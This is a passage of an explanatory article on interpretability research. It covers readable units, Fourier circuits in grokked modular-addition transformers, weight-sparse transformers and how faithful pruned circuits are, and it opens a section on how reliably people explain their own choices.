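Shilov and colleagues tested this on 8,000 texts ending in "an". They used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. It is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six units gave a median of 4.99. In another test, they removed all of the 86,016 units in those layers except the six and four others that rank among the most influential for more than 20% of texts. The median was then only 0.053.

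Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because the others still made vowel words more likely. A researcher who checked the labels by switching off one unit at a time might conclude that none of the six matters. Single lesions in the microprocessor can mislead in a similar way.

The search found thousands of communities. One has nine units that determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", another has eight that help with addition, and a third has seven that help copy a name from earlier in the text. But when the team tested the communities on new text, one of at most 128 units could account for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of cases. The figure was 8.7% for four or more layers and 3.3% for twelve or more. The remaining cases may involve larger groups, or groups that the method failed to find.

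Finding a small set of units that predicts a behaviour is also weaker evidence than it seems, because another set may predict it equally well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines units that supposedly produce a model's false statements. Researchers usually find such units by training a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. If two units nearly always rise and fall together, the probe needs only one of them, and small accidents in the data may determine which one it keeps. The paper recommends checking whether searches on different data select the same units. Shilov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by removing units and measuring the effect.

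### Where packing might happen

Units could be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained transformers with no spare capacity use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP units.

One of her reasons is that compression is much more necessary in the stream than in the MLP layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 units, or 458,752 in total, and all of them read from and write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Her second reason is that if features interfered with each other at every stage, the errors would become too large. A model could use some of its units to correct errors, but she thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. She also cites a Goodfire method called VPD, which divides a model's weights into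 parts and finds fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are units. If a layer were packing many extra computations into its units, the method should find more parts than units.

The grammar experiment by Arora and colleagues fits this view. The circuit was about 100 times smaller when they described it by the activity of the MLP units than by the numbers that the MLP layers add to the stream. Earlier researchers had used those output numbers to compare units with autoencoder features, which made units look worse than they are. Arora and colleagues suggest that the units give a smaller circuit because a fixed rule acts on each unit separately but not on the layer's output, which only mixes the units' results.

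Linsefors presents her view as a current belief, and the evidence for it is still incomplete. Her argument about noise depends partly on toy models, and the number of parts VPD finds depends on how well VPD works. Her view does offer a way to reconcile readable units with the interference that Turner, Wu and Batson found between features, since they attributed the interference to the narrow stream that the features share. Readable units would not remove that interference, so a researcher still could not tell from labels alone which connections matter.

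### Turning the axes

All this evidence about labels depends on judging what counts as one job. Researchers can avoid that judgement by testing whether different systems develop the same axes. If the axes are arbitrary, there is no reason to expect them to match.

In the example of the dog and field photographs, another network might have a unit that tracks dogs perfectly. Of the two tilted units, unit 1 matches it best, with a correlation of 0.8. In the aligned code, the unit that carries D matches it with a correlation of 1. Matching unit by unit therefore reveals a difference that a comparison based on distances would miss, because each pair of photographs is the same distance apart in both codes.

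Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues (2026) introduced a test based on this idea. They found that the axes of vision and hearing networks, and of sensory cortex, match across systems better than randomly rotated axes do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, including Khosla, applied the test to 12 language models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026).

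The researchers gave the models 627 sentences. For each unit in a target system, they used some of the sentences to find the model axis that correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. They repeated this while gradually rotating the model's axes, up to a completely random rotation, and also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. If the model's original axes are arbitrary, they should match as well as randomly rotated ones. If they are fully *canonical*, meaning the comparison itself would pick them out, they should match as well as the axes from the best rotation.

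| Comparison | Original axes | Random rotation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.27 | 0.25 | about 8% |
| Model and brain, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Model and brain, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The brain data came from people who read the sentences in a scanner. In both experiments, rotating the axes worsened the match for all 12 models. When models were compared with each other, the drop was small but appeared in every pair, including two copies of one model trained from different random starting points. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes partially canonical because a single axis carries information that a random direction would not, but the original axes still matched much less well than the best rotation.

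Two models could share an axis that nobody can describe, so de Varda and colleagues also compared the axes with properties that people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant a word is. Rotating the axes made these matches worse too.

The results don't strongly support either side of the dispute over units. Most of the agreement survived the random rotation, probably because a model has so many axes that some will correlate with almost any target. The scanner measures small blocks of tissue, each containing many cells, so the brain comparison can't settle whether single cells have labels, as Barlow proposed. De Varda and colleagues rotated the hidden state of each layer, which in a transformer usually means the residual stream, where Linsefors expects packing. Cammarata's figures concern the units inside MLP layers, and a test on those units might find a larger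 drop in agreement.

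## A small network that learned modular addition

Labels for a language model's units are hard to check because nobody knows which algorithm the model uses. In a very small network, a researcher can work out the whole algorithm and then see whether the units fit it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this for a network that adds two numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023), and found that training had produced an algorithm no programmer would have written.

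### The task and the delayed jump

The network adds numbers modulo 113, so its answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so 7 + 8 = 3. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. But the network receives each number as one of 113 separate symbols, and nothing in its input shows that 8 comes after 7. It has to learn from examples how the symbols are related.

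Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At every step, the training procedure shrank all the weights slightly towards zero, a technique called *weight decay*. The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called *grokking*, in 2022.

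### Adding by turning

The trained network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Two numbers, a cosine and a sine, are enough to store an angle, and two standard identities add angles stored in this way:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 7 and 8, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The two angles add up to 450 degrees, but a full turn doesn't change a cosine or sine, so no step has to subtract 12.

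The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could change the answer. The network avoids this by adding up scores from several *frequencies*. At frequency 5, for example, each hour moves the hand 150 degrees, five times as far as before.

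| Answer to 7 + 8 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

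score of c = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

The first weights applied to each symbol supply the cosines and sines. The attention and MLP layers multiply them together, and the output weights turn the results into scores. Attention is well suited to multiplying because it scales the information from one token by an amount that depends on other tokens.

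### Why the weights look formless

Someone who read the weights directly would probably not notice any of this. For example, if a unit responds to the first number according to the cosine at frequency 42, its responses to 0 through 5 are 1.00, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00 and 0.63. These values look random because adding 1 to the number moves the angle 134 degrees around the circle.

A *discrete Fourier transform* rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus the strengths of a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. The result is also 113 numbers and contains the same information, just as turning the grid preserved the information about dogs and fields. In the new coordinates, the unit's list has only one non-zero entry.

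Nanda and colleagues found that the weights that read the symbols were significant at only six of the 56 frequencies, and that later parts of the network mainly used five of those. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Most of the units therefore have a role we can describe, but only in terms of frequencies. One of the researchers had noticed early on that activity inside the network rose and fell regularly, but explaining this pattern required the mathematics of rotation.

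Networks trained to multiply are hard to analyse without the right theory. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicted that exact analysis would be difficult for operations other than addition, and earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113 and relabelled the numbers before analysing it. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so its exponent can serve as its label, and multiplying two numbers means adding their labels. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113.

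With the ordinary labels, none of the 512 units had more than 85% of its Fourier energy at one frequency, but with the new labels 496 did, even though the network was the same. In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found this mechanism in about 80% of networks trained from different random starting weights.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the theory's Fourier coordinates from the training examples, without relying on a person's insight into arithmetic. For a given first number, they recorded how often each second number occurs with each answer. In the full addition table, choosing a different first number shifts this pattern round the circle. Cosines and sines are the natural coordinates for such shifts, because shifting a wave gives another wave of the same frequency. The derivation assumes a two-layer network that starts with small weights, in which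 the frequencies at first grow almost independently of each other.

### Testing the formula

The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair. The formula with five cosines explains 95% of the variation in those scores with only five adjustable strengths. Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation to test whether the network depends on the parts the formula describes.

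| Change to the trained network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity of the 433 units with single-frequency formulas | 3% higher |
| Replace the scores with the five-cosine formula | 80% lower |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 70% lower |
| Keep only the ten directions of MLP activity that carry the five cosines and sines | 50% lower |
| Remove those ten directions | Worse than guessing |

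Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss substantially. These tests are stronger than an ordinary ablation because the formula specified beforehand which parts of the network should matter. If the network also depended on something else, removing everything outside the formula should have made the predictions worse. Instead, it improved them, probably because it removed remnants of memorisation. The loss was already tiny, however, so the percentage improvements correspond to very small changes in the predictions.

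### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They calculated restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the scores, and excluded loss by removing them and measuring how well the network still did on the training pairs.

During the first 1,400 passes, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was memorising without the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss stayed flat but the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on those frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss also began to fall. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

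Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found similar hidden progress in 20 networks trained on addition modulo 31. Over a period they had chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also trained a separate readout on the hidden units, using only the training pairs. This readout reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the hidden units already carried information that the network's own output weights were not yet using.

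Weight decay favours the Fourier algorithm, which a person can explain, because its sum of squared weights is smaller than that needed to memorise thousands of answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 1,890 small transformers on addition modulo 23 and found that the learning rate needed for grokking was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay.

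Penalising the weights differently may favour a different code. Nanda and colleagues also tried penalising the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which tends to push many weights to exactly zero, but none of these networks grokked. The researchers suggest that this penalty favours computation in a few units, whereas the Fourier algorithm spreads each frequency over many. They tried only three penalty strengths, so a different one might have worked.

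### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the clock and described another, the pizza. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some they held the attention fixed so that it could not multiply. One such network averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven. So does the midpoint of 6 and 9, which also add up to 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in exactly the opposite direction. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the circle like a pizza. Finding the line requires absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units can easily compute those. The score becomes

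|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so a single pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The network compensated by using several frequencies.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency in this network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore fit quite well, so researchers who find a good fit need to compare it with the fit of a rival formula.

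They also varied the strength of attention from fixed to fully trainable. At a certain strength, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict standard, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those arrangements for later work.

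### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. They studied at least 703 trained networks and re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues published. The combined inputs in a pure clock should lie on the rim of a circle, but the inputs to the MLP units in the published clock network filled a disc, as they did in the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

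The networks nevertheless produced different outputs. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the pizza network, but much less in the clock network. The dispute is therefore partly about how much two networks must have in common to count as using the same algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. On the clock, 7 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is 3, 6, 9 or 12. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is on both lists. 113 is prime, so its answers don't divide into exact groups like these, but each frequency favours a loose group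 of answers that are close together on its circle. The correct answer is the one that all the frequencies favour.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed that pattern. Like the account of the crab's stomach rhythm, it holds across many settings of the parts. But it gives less detail about any one network than the pizza formula, which also predicts which pairs will get weak scores. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why some simple networks use every possible frequency but need only a handful when they have an extra layer or can learn their own representation of the inputs.

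The main frequencies also differ between runs of the same training. In four further runs, Nanda and colleagues found three or four each time, in a different combination. This is expected. Multiplying every number by the same factor turns each correct sum modulo 113 into another correct sum, so no frequency has an advantage before training starts.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each unit in a two-layer network. Each unit starts with a mixture of all the frequencies. A frequency grows faster the stronger it is and the better its input and output weights line up, so one with a good start soon dominates the unit. A single unit is still unreliable because it adds errors to the scores, but most of these errors cancel when many units with the same frequency but different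 starting angles contribute. Even a perfect description of one unit would therefore not explain why the network gets the sum right. Some errors remain in the idealised case that He and colleagues analysed. For 7 + 8 modulo 23, the wrong answers 14 and 16 get peaks about half as high as the peak for 15.

### How much carries over to larger models

The Fourier algorithm also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. Changing the weights confirmed that accuracy depends on the frequencies. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other mathematical operations, describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

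Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that does one task, and they could not predict when the jump would come. A language model has many circuits for much harder tasks, and even its method for adding ordinary numbers has to be worked out separately. For most of what it does, nobody has a theory like the mathematics of rotation that would suggest which coordinates to use. Without such a theory, as the multiplication network shows, a researcher who finds no simple pattern in a language model's units can't tell whether the computation is complicated or the coordinates are wrong.

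Wang and colleagues derived coordinates from the training data, an approach that might eventually help. They also used it to predict which frequencies a network would learn for XOR, and experiments confirmed the prediction. But XOR and modular addition have exact symmetries that make the mathematics tractable, and ordinary text has no obvious equivalent.

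## Language models trained to have readable circuits

When researchers can't find good coordinates for a trained network, they can change the training instead, so that the network's own units and connections are easier to read. They can also measure the drawbacks of doing this. The readable network may predict less accurately, or it may predict equally well but need more computing power to train and run.

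### Rudin's case against a trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that a model can often be made readable without losing accuracy. One of her main examples was predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that can draw on more than 100 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules, and on data from Florida the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

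Rudin reasoned that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Her argument works best for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. For images, she pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. She warned that building a readable model can take more computing power and more expert knowledge.

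Language models are a harder case. Larger networks keep predicting text better, so there is no sign that a short list of rules could match them. A readable network that predicts as well as an ordinary one may still exist, but Rudin's examples don't show how to build it or what resources it would take.

### SoLU, an early attempt

In 2022 Anthropic tried to make the units of language models more readable by changing the fixed rule inside each MLP layer. The new rule, SoLU (softmax linear unit), was

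SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Multiplying each unit's input by its share turns inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 into outputs of about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and turns four inputs of 2 into outputs of 0.5 each. This leaves activity concentrated in one unit almost unchanged but shrinks activity spread over many units.

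Evaluators looked at text that strongly activated 600 units, half from ordinary models and half from SoLU models, without knowing which model each unit came from. They quickly found a clear hypothesis about what activated the unit for 35% of the ordinary units and 60% of the SoLU units.

At first, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, restored nearly all of the lost performance. But rescaling can amplify the small values that SoLU has just shrunk. Anthropic's researchers came to believe that the models were still storing features in those small values, so SoLU may have made some features readable by making others even harder to find than before.

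### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between units instead. As in the example of dogs and fields, reading a feature takes fewer connections when a single unit carries it, so a network with few connections should be less likely to spread a feature over many units. Clune and colleagues had seen something similar in simulated evolution, where penalizing connections produced modules.

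Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activity so that only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network could be non-zero.

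To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every *node* an on–off switch, called a mask. A node is a unit, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. A computer then adjusted the masks to minimise

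loss on the task + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training text. The search usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The measure of readability was the number of connections, or *edges*, in the remaining circuit, averaged over the tasks.

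Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense (ordinary) model that had about the same loss on the training text. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how it works:

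1. The opening mark puts a signal into the residual stream, in one channel for single marks and another for double marks.
2. Two units in the first MLP layer read these channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
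4. A positive value there makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

In the attention step, the last token supplies a number called a query, and each earlier token supplies a key and a value. The head multiplies the query by each key, uses softmax to turn the products into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values using those weights. In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type classifier, and the query is always the same positive number.

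Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 2 and that 20 other tokens come before the end of the text.

| Token | Key | Value | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | 3 | 1 | 95% |
| Each of the 20 others | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The head delivers 0.95 to the last token. If the opening mark had been a single quote, its value would have been −1 and the head would have delivered −0.95.

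This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two units and the two attention channels to the rest of the network. The others presumably matter for other text. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text. One, which the researchers picked because it was especially clear, is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere.

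### A prediction from the bracket circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The unpruned model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's small size, because they used a short description of the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody had built into the task.

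Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Even so, the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

Sparse training mainly makes a model's connections readable, which labeling its units can't do. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 units of an ordinary model to explain its choice of verb, but each of those units connects to thousands of numbers in the residual stream.

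### Accuracy or computing power

The 16-fold comparison matched the models on training loss, so the sparse model was no less accurate by that measure. However, Gao and colleagues say that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

When the total size of the model was fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but raised the training loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and also lowered the loss, probably because there were more possible places for each connection.

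Much of the extra computation comes from the hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to compute a change for every weight, including those it is about to set back to zero. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never fully catch up, because even a specially designed chip would need extra space to route each weight separately. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the same work, calls this inefficiency "a terrible cost" but considers it justified because the circuits are so clean.

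Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Qwen3-32B, the model that Cammarata audited, has about 1,000 times as many weights.

Other designs have smaller reported drawbacks. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) changed a model that matches pictures with captions so that it describes each picture with a few active features from a long list. Performance stayed comparable, but the longer list added 14% more parameters to one version's vision network and used so much memory that it limited how far the researchers could take this approach. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows only a few units in each MLP layer to be active at a time, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Both designs avoid the hardware problem because they don't require most weights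 to be zero, but their connections remain dense.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) disputes that language models must perform worse to be interpretable. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to link its output to concepts people understand, to parts of the input and to training data. The model is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and in the company's experiments interpretability improved with scale. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the two groups measure different things. Researchers can identify which concepts influenced a model's answer without having a circuit small enough to draw.

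### Reading dense models through sparse ones

The best models will probably remain dense, so researchers could instead make an existing model sparse, which would take less compute than training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from image networks that were already trained. The remaining circuits had fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. When circuits had to match their networks equally closely, those in the pruned networks contained slightly more nodes than those in the original. This suggests deleting weights after training does not reorganise the computation. However, the study removed at most 90% of the weights, far fewer than Gao and colleagues did.

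Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. They trained the pair to predict text well even when a bridge switched the computation from one model to the other partway through.

The researchers then used the sparse model as a guide to the dense one. They gave both models text with an opening double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote-type classifier to its value for a single mark, and applied the change to the dense model through the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar change to a feature for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. The results show that changing one readable channel can steer the dense model, but not that the two models use the same circuit.

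*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead breaks an existing model's weights into sparse parts, which avoids training a second language model.

### Circuits that pruning invents

Switching off most of a network can also change what the remaining parts do. Earlier studies had found that switching off selected parts of a network with random weights can be enough to make it perform well on image tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested whether the pruning method had a similar problem. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

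He then pruned a model for a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but there is no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for the nonsensical task.

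Pruning also changed what nodes meant. One node was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the pruned circuit. Someone who labelled it by looking only at the circuit would have misdescribed the complete model.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer.

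| Names in the sentence | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him | him |
| Leo, then Peter | him | her |

The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits almost always failed when the genders were the same, which means they used the second name. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the task, but they described a rule the model didn't follow.

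Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to average values. He now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros, but called his demonstration of changed roles "very crisp".

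Normalisation also lets pruned circuits perform artificially well, much as it let SoLU models keep hidden features. Pruning reduces a model's activity, so the normalisation step magnifies what is left and turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

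Another reply to Drori proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off. Suppose one discarded node raises the right answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit looks complete. An adversary would switch off only the first, lowering the score by 3 and showing that the circuit is incomplete.

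Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful by the strictest standard, which allows a discarded node to take any value it normally has, not just its average. Drori says his results show a flaw in the pruning, not in sparse training. But the 16-fold figure depends on the pruning. The same method was used on sparse and dense models, so a flaw in it could have shrunk both sets of circuits, and nobody has yet shown whether the gap remains with a more faithful method.

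### Describing one weight at a time

Removing only one weight avoids most of this problem, because the rest of the model keeps working normally. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to describe those places. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model, for example, affects predictions at the words "import" and "from".

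To score a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired (the recovery). They then restored it only where the description did not apply (the inverse).

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text. For the strictest measure, they checked each description on ten new pieces of text.

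| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights in MLP layers. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold between them. This result doesn't rely on pruned circuits, and it supports the claim that sparse training makes a model more readable. But 85% of the non-zero weights sampled from the most readable model still failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation, but their total includes the weights that are zero.

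Some failures may come from the descriptions rather than the weights. For example, one weight stops the model from closing a quotation too early. When the programs describing it could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a quotation. When they could also use the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. The programs still can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Using a different language model to write the programs changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the sparse models always had higher pass rates. A description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

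## What people and language models say about their own workings

Unlike worms and microprocessors, people and language models can answer questions about how they reached a decision. If the answers were reliable, researchers could sometimes use them instead of recordings, probes and lesions. To check an answer, an experimenter has to know independently what caused the decision, and the surest way to know that is to cause the decision experimentally.

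### People's reasons for their choices

In one of several such experiments described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

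In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions, including one that asked them to name a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight questions, such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since 10% would have given the expected answer without learning the pairs, but the experiment can't show which students were wrong.

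Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at the same time. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited the twirling instead, although it hadn't helped anyone solve the problem.

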